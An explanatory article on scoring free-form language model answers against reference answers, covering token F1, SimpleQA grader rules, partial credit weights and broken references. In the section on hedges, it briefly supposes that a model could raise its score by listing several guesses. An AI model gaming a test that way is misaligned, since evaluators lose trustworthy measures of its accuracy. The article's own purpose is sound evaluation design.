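# Scoring free-form language model answers as fully correct, partially correct or incorrect against a reference answer

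## How does a written answer become a number?

Graded answer scoring measures how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer open questions. An open question has no list of options, so the model's reply can be anything from one word to several paragraphs. A grader compares the reply with an answer written in advance and labels it fully correct, partially correct or incorrect. The labels for the whole test are then combined into a single accuracy figure, in which a partially correct reply often counts as half a correct one. Multiple-choice tests are easier to score, since a program can check the chosen letter, but they include the right answer among the options the model sees.

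The reference answer (many papers call it the gold answer) is the answer written or approved in advance, and the candidate answer is the text the model produced. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) uses both terms. The grader can be a person, a fixed procedure or a second language model. The label is the grader's verdict on one answer, and the aggregate score combines the labels of all the answers.

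Take the question "When and where was the Treaty of Versailles signed?", with the reference answer "28 June 1919, in the Hall of Mirrors at the Palace of Versailles". The question asks for a time and a place, and the reference gives the place at two levels of detail, the room and the building. Suppose five models reply as follows:

- Full sentence: "Germany and the Allied powers signed the treaty on June 28, 1919, inside the Hall of Mirrors of the Versailles palace."
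- No room: "28 June 1919, at the Palace of Versailles."
- Date only: "28 June 1919."
- Wrong year: "28 June 1920, in the Hall of Mirrors at the Palace of Versailles."
- No answer: "I don't know."

Anyone with the reference can tell that the full-sentence answer is right and the answer with the wrong year is wrong. Two widely used automatic measures, exact match and token F1, do not score the full-sentence answer higher.

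### Counting shared words

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, used both measures. Exact match scores a candidate answer 1 if it is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. Before comparing the two texts, the program puts them in lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. *BOS Summary* (2026), which lists these steps, still uses both measures.

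Token F1 gives credit for overlap. It treats each text as a bag of tokens (here, words) and ignores their order:

P = shared words / words in the candidate

R = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the fraction of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. R is recall, the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. The last line, F1, simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. When a question has several references, the program keeps the highest F1.

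After tidying, the Versailles reference has 11 words: 28, june, 1919, in, hall, of, mirrors, at, palace, of, versailles. The wrong-year answer also has 11 words, and 10 of them match, so its precision and recall are both 10/11 and its F1 is 0.91. The full sentence has 17 words, and 9 of them occur in the reference, so its precision is 9/17 (0.53), its recall is 9/11 (0.82) and its F1 is 18/28 (0.64).

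| Candidate | Words after tidying | Words shared with reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 17 | 9 | 0.64 |
| No room | 7 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Date only | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Wrong year | 11 | 10 | 0.91 |
| No answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The false answer gets the highest score because the year is only one word in eleven, and the formula gives "1919" the same weight as "of". Exact match does no better here, since it gives all five candidates zero.

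These measures made more sense for the test that Rajpurkar and colleagues built, where every answer was a stretch of text copied from the passage and there were few ways to write a correct one. Even so, when they scored one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly, and the average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

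Language models write longer answers, and length alone lowers F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 if the article is removed before scoring, as is usual. The same paper reports results for GPT-4o-mini on a test about long conversations, where only the instructions on how to answer changed. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse replies, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference between models.

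Studies before 2025 had found that word matching undercounts correct answers from language models. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked by hand the answers of 12 systems to 301 factual questions. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when its prompt contained no sample questions. EMDR², a specialised question-answering system, scored 53.2% and 73.1% on the same two measures, so the gap between the systems shrank from about 40 points to less than two. Some of the missing credit was due to incomplete references rather than wording. The judges could use a search engine and could accept answers that the references lacked, such as "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing where the reference had "Peking". A grader who sticks closely to the reference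 would still reject such answers.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, using human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. The correlation with those verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, and was 0.85 for the best language-model grader. Comparing F1 with a yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off, and the most favourable of the several they tried raised F1's correlation only to 0.45.

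In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sorted about 8,800 answers into eight classes, from exact to contradictory, and checked how often a measure gave the more correct of two answers the higher score. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap as token F1 does, succeeded 51.6% and 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not test token F1, but F1 can also give a contradiction a high score, because a contradiction can reuse nearly every word of the reference.

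### Three labels and sometimes a fourth

A grader who reads for meaning can ignore an answer's wording and judge what it asserts. Roughly, a fully correct answer says what the reference says, with no significant omission or contradiction. A partially correct answer has core elements of the reference, those needed to answer the question at all, but it lacks required detail, is imprecise, or adds detail that the rubric (the grader's written instructions) penalises. An answer that fits neither description is incorrect.

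Rubrics adapt this outline to their subject. *Dingent* (Kong, Bei and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions from biological databases. A fully correct answer contained every requested component and no unsupported biological claim. A partially correct answer had "a material correct component with a limited omission or a noncentral imprecision". A wrong species, disease, entity or relation made an answer incorrect, even if the rest was good.

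Under rules like these, the full sentence about Versailles is fully correct. The date-only answer is partially correct because it gives the right date but omits the place. The wrong-year answer is incorrect, even though its place is exactly right, because the year is central to the question. The answer that omits the room is harder to score. Naming the palace does answer "where", but the reference also names the hall, so a grader has to decide whether the question required that much detail.

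"I don't know" fits none of the three labels well. It doesn't answer the question, but it won't mislead anyone, whereas "28 June 1920" might. Some tests therefore have a separate label for questions that the model did not attempt. This label needs care when a question has no answer, because a refusal can then be the right reply. For QuAC, a test made of conversations about a text, *BOS Summary* requires the model to abstain to get credit if at least half of the references mark the question as unanswerable from the text. Kong and colleagues were stricter about the form of the reply. When a database held no matching record, they required the answer to state exactly that, and they rejected claims that no such thing exists in nature.

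### Where the labels came from

Graded verdicts on free-form answers are older than language models. TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups test search systems on shared material, began testing question answering in 1999. According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, human assessors that year marked each response correct or incorrect. A system could return up to five responses per question, and its score was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct one. If the first correct response was in second place, the system earned half a point, regardless of how complete that response was.

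In the next year's test, assessors could now mark a response "unsupported" if it was correct but the document returned with it did not show that it was. The test reported a "strict" score, which counted unsupported responses as wrong, and a "lenient" score, which counted them as right. Both terms have different meanings in present-day scoring.

*Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) lists the four verdicts in use by 2002: wrong, not supported, not exact and right. "Not exact" covered responses that contained a correct answer along with extra text, and also those "missing bits of the answer". It was the closest label in these tests to partially correct, but it earned no credit because only "right" counted. The organisers had reason to be strict, because in 2001 assessors had accepted a jumble of fragments mentioning Mud Island, Mississippi and Memphis as an answer to the question of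 which US river is called the Big Muddy. An assessor working to the 2002 rules would probably have marked the full sentence about Versailles "not exact" because it also names the signatories, though most present-day rubrics would pass it.

A class with the words "partially correct" in its name came from research on teaching software. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, wanted a program that could react sensibly when a student explained something in a sentence or two. They sorted student answers into five classes:

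- correct;
- partially correct incomplete;
- contradictory;
- irrelevant;
- non domain, which took in "I don't know" and remarks such as "You are stupid".

The tutor had to reply differently to each class of answer. A student whose answer was incomplete should hear that it was right so far but had gaps. A student who had contradicted the reference needed to change the answer rather than add to it.

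Dzikovska and colleagues used rules to label one of their two collections of answers. Earlier researchers had split each reference answer into small facts, or facets, and marked which of them the student had understood. An answer that contradicted any facet was labelled "contradictory". Otherwise, it was "correct" if it covered every expected facet and "partially correct incomplete" if it covered only some. An answer that covered none was "irrelevant" unless a manual check moved it to "non domain". If the Versailles reference has a date facet and a place facet, the wrong-year answer is "contradictory" whether or not it gets the place right.

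*SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a public competition, held the following year, that used these labels. Nine teams built programs to predict the label from the question, the reference and the student's answer. In one example, the reference was "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt", and a student had written that the water dried up and left the salt. The organisers also set simpler versions with three labels and with two, and in both they merged "partially correct incomplete" into "incorrect". Answers labelled "partially correct incomplete" made up 23% of the training answers in one collection and 27% in the other.

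Both traditions recognised incomplete answers, but neither gave them a fraction of a point. The labels on student answers were used to choose a reply, and TREC counted only right answers.

### From labels to one score

To turn three labels into one number, somebody has to decide what a partially correct answer is worth. Let f be the share of answers that are fully correct and p the share that are partially correct. Let w be the partial-credit weight, a number from 0 to 1. Weighted accuracy is then

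S(w) = f + w p

Suppose a grader marks 60 of a model's 100 answers fully correct, 20 partially correct and 20 incorrect, so f is 0.60 and p is 0.20. With w = 0, only fully correct answers count, and the strict accuracy is 60%. With w = 1, partially correct answers count as much as fully correct ones, and the lenient accuracy is 80%. With w = 0.5, partially correct answers get half credit, and the score is 60% + 10% = 70%.

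The score rises linearly with slope p as w goes from 0 to 1, so lenient accuracy exceeds strict accuracy by exactly p, the share of partially correct answers. For the model above, raising w by 0.1 adds two percentage points to the score. A model that never gives a partially correct answer has the same score at every weight. A weight of one half is common, though that doesn't mean there is a good argument for it.

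For their secondary measure, Kong and colleagues scored fully correct answers as 1, partially correct answers as 0.5 and incorrect answers as 0. They asked each system 55 questions, three times each, for a total of 165 attempts per system. Their own system, Dingent, gave 99 fully correct, 14 partially correct and 52 incorrect answers. A simpler program with the same language model and databases gave 104, 28 and 33, respectively.

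| System | Strict (w = 0) | Half credit (w = 0.5) | Lenient (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingent | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.5% |
| Simpler program | 63.0% | 71.5% | 80.0% |

The simpler program leads in every column, by 3 points under strict scoring and 11.5 under lenient scoring. Its answers were partially correct twice as often, so each increase in the weight given to partial correctness raises its score twice as much.

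The formula also doesn't specify which answers count toward the total. In the example of 100 questions, suppose 10 of the 20 incorrect answers were "I don't know". The half-credit score stays at 70% if the test builder keeps those answers in the total with no credit, but rises to 77.8% (70 points out of 90 answers) if the builder removes them.

Kong and colleagues faced a similar choice, because 18 of Dingent's attempts and 3 of the simpler program's exceeded a time or computing limit or crashed. They counted those attempts as incorrect, which seems fair from the viewpoint of a user who needed an answer. Excluding them would make strict accuracy 67.3% for Dingent and 64.2% for the simpler program, reversing their order. Neither lead is large enough to show which program is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the original 3-point difference ran from about 14 points in the simpler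 program's favour to 8 in Dingent's.

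## When is an answer fully correct?

Before giving an answer the top label, a grader normally checks four things. For the question about the Treaty of Versailles, they work out as follows:

- Every required element is present. "28 June 1919" falls short because the question also asks where.
- The meaning matches the reference, in any wording. "June 28th, 1919" is as good as "28 June 1919".
- Nothing contradicts the reference. A correct date doesn't rescue an answer that puts the signing in central Paris.
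- The model settles on one answer. "Either 28 June 1919 at Versailles or 10 September 1919 at Saint-Germain" includes the right date and place, but the reader still has to choose.

"Required" is the hardest word to define here. The answer that named the palace but not the room was difficult to score because it was unclear whether the room was required.

### Equivalence in one direction

A natural first definition is that a fully correct answer is equivalent to the reference. Ordinary equivalence works both ways, though, and grading shouldn't. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian and colleagues define a one-way relation instead. Given a question and a passage that contains the answer, a candidate can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions:

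(i) It has all the relevant information that the reference has, or more.

(ii) It adds nothing misleading and no great amount of superfluous detail.

The words "or more" make the relation one-way. For a question in their data about acquired causes of immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted an answer that also mentioned immunosuppressive medication. If the longer answer had been the reference, "HIV/AIDS" alone could have failed because it leaves out a relevant cause. Condition (i) covers only relevant information, so a candidate that omits something irrelevant or misleading from the reference still deserves full credit.

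Which information is relevant depends on the question and sometimes on the passage. When the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already contains the word "teachers". When the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, "Queen Bees" can replace "women" only because Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor in the passage. A grader who saw only the two answers would probably reject "Queen Bees".

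To apply the definition, Bulian and colleagues asked raters up to four yes-or-no questions. Raters first decided whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they decided whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If so, the candidate was equivalent. If not, raters recorded whether it omitted important information and whether it added misleading or excessive information. They judged 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent.

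### Which omissions are significant?

Graders usually tell relevant detail from background by going back to the question. The rubric in *EmbGen* (2026) has them use the question to separate required elements from secondary ones. If the question is how someone died, the cause of death is required, and any other narrative detail in the reference is typically secondary. The prompt for grading law exams in *LEXam* (2025) treats the reference as containing everything a perfect response needs, but it also makes an exception: the candidate doesn't have to repeat the books and articles that the reference cites.

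A grader can apply this principle by deleting a detail from the reference and checking whether every part of the question still has an answer. Deleting "28 June 1919" leaves "when" unanswered, so omitting the date is significant. If "in the Hall of Mirrors" is deleted, "at the Palace of Versailles" still answers "where". By this test the room is background, and the answer that names the palace but not the room is fully correct.

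"Where" doesn't specify how detailed the answer should be. "In France" also loosely answers the question, but few graders would accept it. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) borrows rules from trivia competitions, whose judges have decades of experience with such disputes. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference is "France", "Europe" is incorrect, but it would be acceptable if "Europe" were the intended answer. The reference is therefore evidence of how precise an answer the question's writer wanted. On this view, the mention of the Hall of Mirrors counts against an answer that names only the palace.

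Dates raise the same problem. In an example from *CFMatch* (2024), which draws on the same trivia rules, "1945" is a correct answer to what year World War II ended, although the reference is "Sep 2, 1945". But Li and colleagues mark "2021" incorrect as an answer to when Joe Biden became president, where the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". The first question asks only for a year, while "when" leaves the required precision to the reference, and Li and colleagues require exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation.

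*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, which addresses this problem by specifying the kind of answer required. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both good answers, and had to specify "which city" or "which company" instead.

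The Versailles question would not have passed these checks. "Fully correct" seems the better verdict on an answer that names the palace but not the room, because a palace is a natural answer to "where" and nothing in the question suggests that a room is needed. But a grader could disagree without misreading anything.

### The SimpleQA instructions

Wei and colleagues also wrote instructions for a language model that grades the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no label for partial correctness. Other researchers have copied them widely. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) and *Lost in the Noise* (2026) all reuse the wording, down to the examples about Barack Obama's daughters. A correct answer has to contain all the "important information" in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. Examples then show what this means in practice:

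| Issue | Reference | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference holds more than the question asks | Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding | "Season 7, Episode 20" is correct, and so is "White Wedding" |
| Question implies the missing detail | San Francisco, California | "San Francisco" is correct |
| Number | 120k | "124k" is correct, "113k" is incorrect, "around 100k" is not attempted |
| Hedging | Malia and Sasha | Naming both daughters while expressing doubt is correct |
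| Spelling of a name | Hyung Won Chung | "Hyoong Won Choong" is correct |

In the "White Wedding" example, the question is in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters marry. Either the number or the title identifies the episode, so a candidate answer needs only one of them. This follows the question-first principle, which also favours accepting the Versailles answer without the room as fully correct.

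Under the rule on implied details, an answer can leave out what a reader can clearly infer from the question. "San Francisco" passes when the question is which city is home to OpenAI, and "Michelle" passes as the name of Barack Obama's wife. Inference can reasonably fill in context, such as a state or a surname, but the answer should still include everything the question explicitly asks for. For example, "28 June 1919" is an incomplete answer about the Treaty of Versailles because the question also asks for the place, even though a grader could argue that the treaty's name gives it away.

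The prompt in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) has a slightly broader exception. It allows minor omissions if the missing information is easy to infer from the question or "not critical to identifying the gold target", such as a redundant modifier or a title. This wording does not settle the Versailles dispute, because whether the Hall of Mirrors is critical depends on whether the target is a building or a room.

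#### How close does a number have to be?

The original instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. In "120k" that figure is the 2, which stands for tens of thousands, so a grader rounds the candidate to the nearest ten thousand. Answers of 124k and 115k both round to 120k and pass, whereas 113k rounds to 110k and fails. "Around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, on the grounds that they neither confirm nor contradict the reference.

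One of the examples breaks this rule. The instructions accept "1.75" for a person's height when the reference is "1.73 m". The example is meant to show that a candidate may leave out the unit, but 1.75 does not equal 1.73 to the last significant figure.

While revising the test at Google for *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each response ten times under the original instructions, then read the responses whose grades varied most. In one, the reference answer was 200 stars classified per hour, and the model being tested calculated 180. The grades may have varied because the trailing zeros in "200" are ambiguous. If only the 2 is significant, 180 rounds to 200 and passes, but if all three figures are significant, it fails.

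Their remedy was to write an acceptable range into each numeric reference. Small counts, generally up to 50, still need an exact match, as do identifiers and mathematical constants. Quantities from 51 to 10,000 generally get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. For the number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019, the reference became 8,282 with a range from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. On the same 1,073 questions, rewriting the references in this way raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, from 56.5% to 58.4%. (The score is a harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones.)

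Ranges make verdicts more consistent, but someone still has to choose them well. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. The original grader failed an answer that was off by 46, which seems harsh. But the revised range of 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 seems generous for a question that asks for an exact number.

An answer can also lose full credit for being more precise than the reference. In its grading examples, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28, because the answer gives more detail than the question requires.

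#### Hedges and lists of guesses

Under the original instructions, a model may express doubt as long as it gives the full reference answer and nothing incorrect. For example, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. An answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect even if the model expresses doubt. If Wout Weghorst scored a certain goal, an answer that names him and adds that another player may have scored too is incorrect.

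The grader needs a rule for responses that list several guesses, since a model could otherwise raise its score by listing them. The original SimpleQA prompt tells the grader to mark a list of three possible pairs of daughters as incorrect, even though one pair is right. Haas and colleagues changed this verdict to "not attempted" and stated the rule more directly. A response may mention several candidates, but it must eventually commit to one, which the grader then judges. They also tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. Both versions of the test are available in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a UK government code repository. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes grading with the revised prompt.

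Without a partial label, a grader cannot mark an incomplete answer as partly right. "Malia." on its own is graded as incorrect under both versions, whereas an answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter is graded as not attempted. Both answers name the same daughter, and they differ only in whether they acknowledge that the other is missing.

Copying these instructions into another test is risky because they rely on questions with one short, indisputable answer. If a reference runs to several sentences, the grader mostly has to decide which information is "important", and small changes to the wording of the instructions matter more. A condensed version in *DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026) drops the word "important" and requires a correct answer to "fully contain the gold target information". A grader that applied this wording literally could fail the Versailles answer for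 omitting the room.

### When every part has to match

Some graders allow no omissions. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to check answers to mathematics and science problems. Their main grading prompts require every part of a multi-part answer to match the reference, and a partial match counts as incorrect. The parts can come in any order unless the problem specifies one. This strictness makes sense for an equation with two solutions, such as 27/7 and −8/7, because a candidate who finds only one hasn't solved it.

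The same prompts allow differences in form. The expressions (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 count as the same answer, and numbers may differ within a rounding tolerance. The grader compares only the final answer with the reference and ignores errors in the reasoning that led to it. If a model gives an answer and then negates it at the end, the grader records a refusal.

To apply this rule to prose, a grader must first decide what counts as a part. A grader who requires every part would reject the Versailles answer that gives only the date, but would reject the answer that omits the room only if the room counted as a separate part. In the "White Wedding" example, a grader who treated the number and the title as separate parts would require both, although either one identifies the episode.

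*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses different rules for lists and explanations. A list must be complete, so "Red and Blue" fails if the reference is "Red, Yellow, and Blue". An explanation only has to give the same core mechanism as the reference. For example, if the reference is that something "draws out moisture to create a brine and inhibits harmful bacteria", an answer about conditions that inhibit harmful bacteria and promote fermentation passes, even though it mentions neither moisture nor brine. A different explanation fails, even if it is valid. This division seems sensible because list items are easier to count than the parts of an explanation, but the grader still has to decide what the core of a mechanism is.

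### Faults in the reference

All these rules assume that the reference answer is sound. Wei and colleagues tested that assumption by having a third person answer 1,000 of their questions, after two others had agreed on each reference answer. The automatic grader marked 56 of the new answers incorrect. Fifteen of those were grader mistakes, and 13 were mistakes by the person answering, including seven incomplete answers. The other 28 came from faults in the test, which suggests that the test has an error rate of about 3%.

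Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed or more than one answer was correct. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. When several answers are valid, test builders can list them all as references or drop the question. Haas and colleagues removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one distinct answer. They also corrected dates that were more or less specific than the question required.

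References can also go out of date. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that test builders set the reference when they create a dataset, but the accepted answer may later change, or may differ between regions. A grader who knows the current answer then has to choose between the facts and the reference, and language models often rely on their prior knowledge instead of the reference. Tying the question to a point in time avoids much of this problem. For example, SimpleQA's question writers had to name the season when asking who a television character's partner is.

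A reference may also omit details that the question asks for. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 92 questions about narrative texts, with and without access to earlier passages. They graded the answers once against short references and once against the source text. When the earlier passages were hidden, the number of answers judged complete against the source fell from 51 to 42, but agreement with the references showed no clear change. The references lacked some of the requested details, so an answer could omit them too without scoring lower.

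#### A label for broken references

Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, gave their grader a separate label for a reference that can't do its job. Jarvis is a speech agent that joins meetings and answers questions about a shared document. The grader, a language model, labels each answer correct, partial, wrong or "gold broken". The test for the last label is whether any correct answer could have matched the reference. Under their rubric, a reference is broken if:

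- it is only a marker, such as "BIBREF19", left over from a citation;
- it breaks off before it reaches the fact;
- it is a stray character or too corrupted to read;
- it answers a different question, as when "yes" is the reference for a question that isn't a yes-or-no question.

A reference that breaks off after stating the fact is still usable. When a question has several references, an answer is fully correct if it matches any of them, even if they disagree.

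Questions with broken references don't count toward the total, so they don't affect a model's score. Oh and colleagues compared four models and dropped a question for all four if the grader had marked its reference as broken while grading any one of them. This kept the set of questions the same for every model.

The label works better for unreadable references than for false ones. Strictly, the test covers false references, since no correct answer could match one. But this grader saw only the question, the references and the answer, and without the document it had no way to tell that a well-formed reference was false. For another part of the study, Oh and colleagues gave the grader the whole document and told it to judge against that, since the reference might be incomplete or wrong. A grader might also excuse a bad answer by blaming the reference. Checking references before anyone sees the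 answers would prevent this. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution with a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, deciding whether each question could be answered from the source before looking at the models' answers.

### What graders need to know in advance

"Significant", "important" and "minor" are words of degree, so two graders could agree exactly on what an answer lacks and still choose different scores. For example, a five-point rubric in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) has "significant omissions" at score 2 and "very minor omissions" at score 4. The completeness labels in *EmbGen* also overlap. An answer is "Strong" if all required elements are present and "Adequate" if it meets the main requirements but lacks one secondary detail from the reference. The Versailles answer without the room fits both descriptions if the room is a secondary detail.

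Bulian and colleagues at first asked raters only whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and kept the exact definition in the general task description. Raters were often confused, and did better once the question itself said what the second answer must not omit or add. The researchers also avoided the word "equivalence" in the task, because raters might have understood it in different ways.

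Other decisions have to be made question by question. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) describes how trivia writers specify acceptable and unacceptable answers beforehand. Disputes still arise, as when a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* had to name a fibre-optic surgical instrument and gave "endoscope", which is more general than the expected answer, "laparoscope". The contestant lost the point until a panel of judges reversed the ruling.

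For "no significant omissions" to mean the same thing to two graders, the test builder needs to settle at least these matters before grading starts:

- which elements of each reference are required and which are background;
- how precise each type of answer must be, for instance to the day for a date or to the building for a place;
- what range of values is acceptable for each number;
- whether a list needs every item, and whether the order matters;
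- which details a grader may take as understood from the question;
- which label to choose when two seem to fit;
- what to do when the reference is faulty or another answer is also valid.

Some rubrics have explicit rules for borderline answers. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a date is either correct or incorrect, and one with the right month and year but the wrong day is incorrect. Oh and colleagues tell graders who are torn between "correct" and "partial" to choose "partial".

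For the Versailles question, a short note beside the reference would be enough: "Required: 28 June 1919; Palace of Versailles. Optional: Hall of Mirrors." Two graders with that note would both mark the answer that omits the room as fully correct. A test builder who wants the room should make it required and change the question from "where" to "in which room".

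## What makes an answer only partially correct?

An answer can fall short of fully correct because it contains too little, too much or something false. Many rubrics have only one label between correct and incorrect, so answers with very different faults can end up sharing it. The question about the Treaty of Versailles can illustrate five cases:

- Missing element: "28 June 1919." The place is absent.
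- Too little precision: "June 1919, at the Palace of Versailles." Both parts are there, but the date lacks a day.
- Correct extra detail: the full-sentence answer, which also names Germany and the Allied powers as the signatories.
- False extra detail: "28 June 1919, at the Palace of Versailles, and it took effect the same day." The treaty took effect on 10 January 1920.
- Wrong side claim: "28 June 1919, in the Royal Chapel of the Palace of Versailles." The date and building are right, but the room is wrong.

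The reference names the Hall of Mirrors, so a grader can catch the wrong room using the reference alone. The grader has to know or look up when the treaty took effect to catch the false claim about that date.

### Eight classes in order

The eight classes that Yotkova and colleagues defined separate most of these cases. The table lists them from most to least correct, using one of their example questions, which asks for three cities in Europe, and an assumed reference answer of "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

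| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | "Paris, Rome and Madrid" |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | "The capitals of France, Italy and Spain" |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | "Oslo, Vienna and Prague" |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | "Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals" |
| Partial | Only some of the required information | "Paris and Rome" |
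| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" |
| Invalid | Wrong | "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo" |
| Contradictory | Denies the reference or the question's premise | "Europe has no cities" |

The top three classes rank as equally correct. Overinclusive-valid answers rank equal to or slightly below them, and contradictory answers rank equal to or slightly below invalid ones. Every other step down the ranking is a definite drop in correctness.

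If the correct answer is Paris, Rome and Madrid, a reader given "Paris and Rome" is missing one city, while a reader given "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" has all three but also a false belief about Cairo. The ranking places the second answer lower, which seems reasonable for factual questions, though a person who can easily check the list might prefer the longer answer. Yotkova and colleagues call the order a design choice and let test builders adapt the relative ranking of partial and overinclusive-valid answers to their needs.

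Even eight classes don't separate every kind of flaw. An answer that omits the place and one that omits the day are both "partial". The Royal Chapel answer could be overinclusive-invalid, because it adds a false detail to a correct answer, or contradictory, because it conflicts with the reference. "June 1919, in the Royal Chapel" is both imprecise and wrong, but each answer gets only one label, so no class fits it naturally.

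#### How well people and the labels agreed

Yotkova and colleagues built their 8,827 examples from three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. For each question, they gave the reference answer to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked it to write an answer of a particular class. This produced roughly equal numbers of answers in every class, whereas ordinary model answers would be spread less evenly.

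Two people then relabelled 1,638 of the examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.779 between their labels and the intended ones. It rose to 0.825 when near misses counted as partial agreement, and to 0.879 under a weighting that penalises large disagreements more heavily. These increases suggest that most disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Only one person labelled each example, so these figures don't show how often two people would agree.

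#### Word overlap against the order

Yotkova and colleagues used these labels to test whether automatic measures rank the classes in the same order. They compared average scores for every pair of classes except pairs within the top three, which left 25 pairs. BLEU put 14 of them in the wrong order, and ROUGE-L and METEOR, another word-overlap measure, got 12 wrong each. Random scores would get about half wrong.

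Partial answers caused many of the metrics' errors. When the researchers compared individual answers, ROUGE-L scored an equivalent answer above a partial one only 23% of the time, BLEU 36% and METEOR 41%. A partial answer can repeat words from the reference that a paraphrase replaces. Token F1 similarly gave the Versailles answer that left out the room a higher score than the full sentence.

The test was difficult for word-matching measures by design, because the model that wrote the equivalent answers was told to use different wording. But they also did badly on additions. BLEU scored an answer with a true addition above one with a false addition in 35% of comparisons, ROUGE-L in 28% and METEOR in 36%.

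The researchers' own measure, CAP, got only 4 of the 25 pairs wrong. It turns the reference and the candidate into full statements and uses a language model to estimate whether each follows from the other. For the step from statement a to statement b, the score is

D(a → b) = P(b follows from a) + 0.3 × P(a neither implies nor contradicts b)

and the two directions combine as

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

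Omissions and additions lower different terms of this formula. "28 June 1919" follows from the Versailles reference, but the reference doesn't follow from it. If the estimates were perfectly confident, this partial answer would score 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. The full sentence implies the reference but adds the signatories, which the reference doesn't mention, so it would score 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15, or about 0.41.

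The actual averages were 0.84 for partial answers and 0.50 for overinclusive-valid ones, the reverse of the intended order. Weighting the first direction below one half would put the two perfectly confident scores in the intended order. Even an automatic score therefore depends on someone deciding whether omissions or additions are worse.

### Checking for contradictions first

Most rubrics squeeze these classes into three or four labels, and the order in which a grader checks for faults then affects the result. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciEducator*, set out an explicit order for grading answers to 500 questions about science videos. Their grader, a language model called Qwen3-Max, works through three steps:

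1. Look for an error that contradicts the reference, such as a wrong number. If there is one, the answer is incorrect.
2. Compare the answer with the key points of the reference. If it covers all of them, in any wording, and the rest of the answer contains no errors, it is fully correct.
3. If it covers only some key points and contains no errors, it is partially correct and earns half a point.

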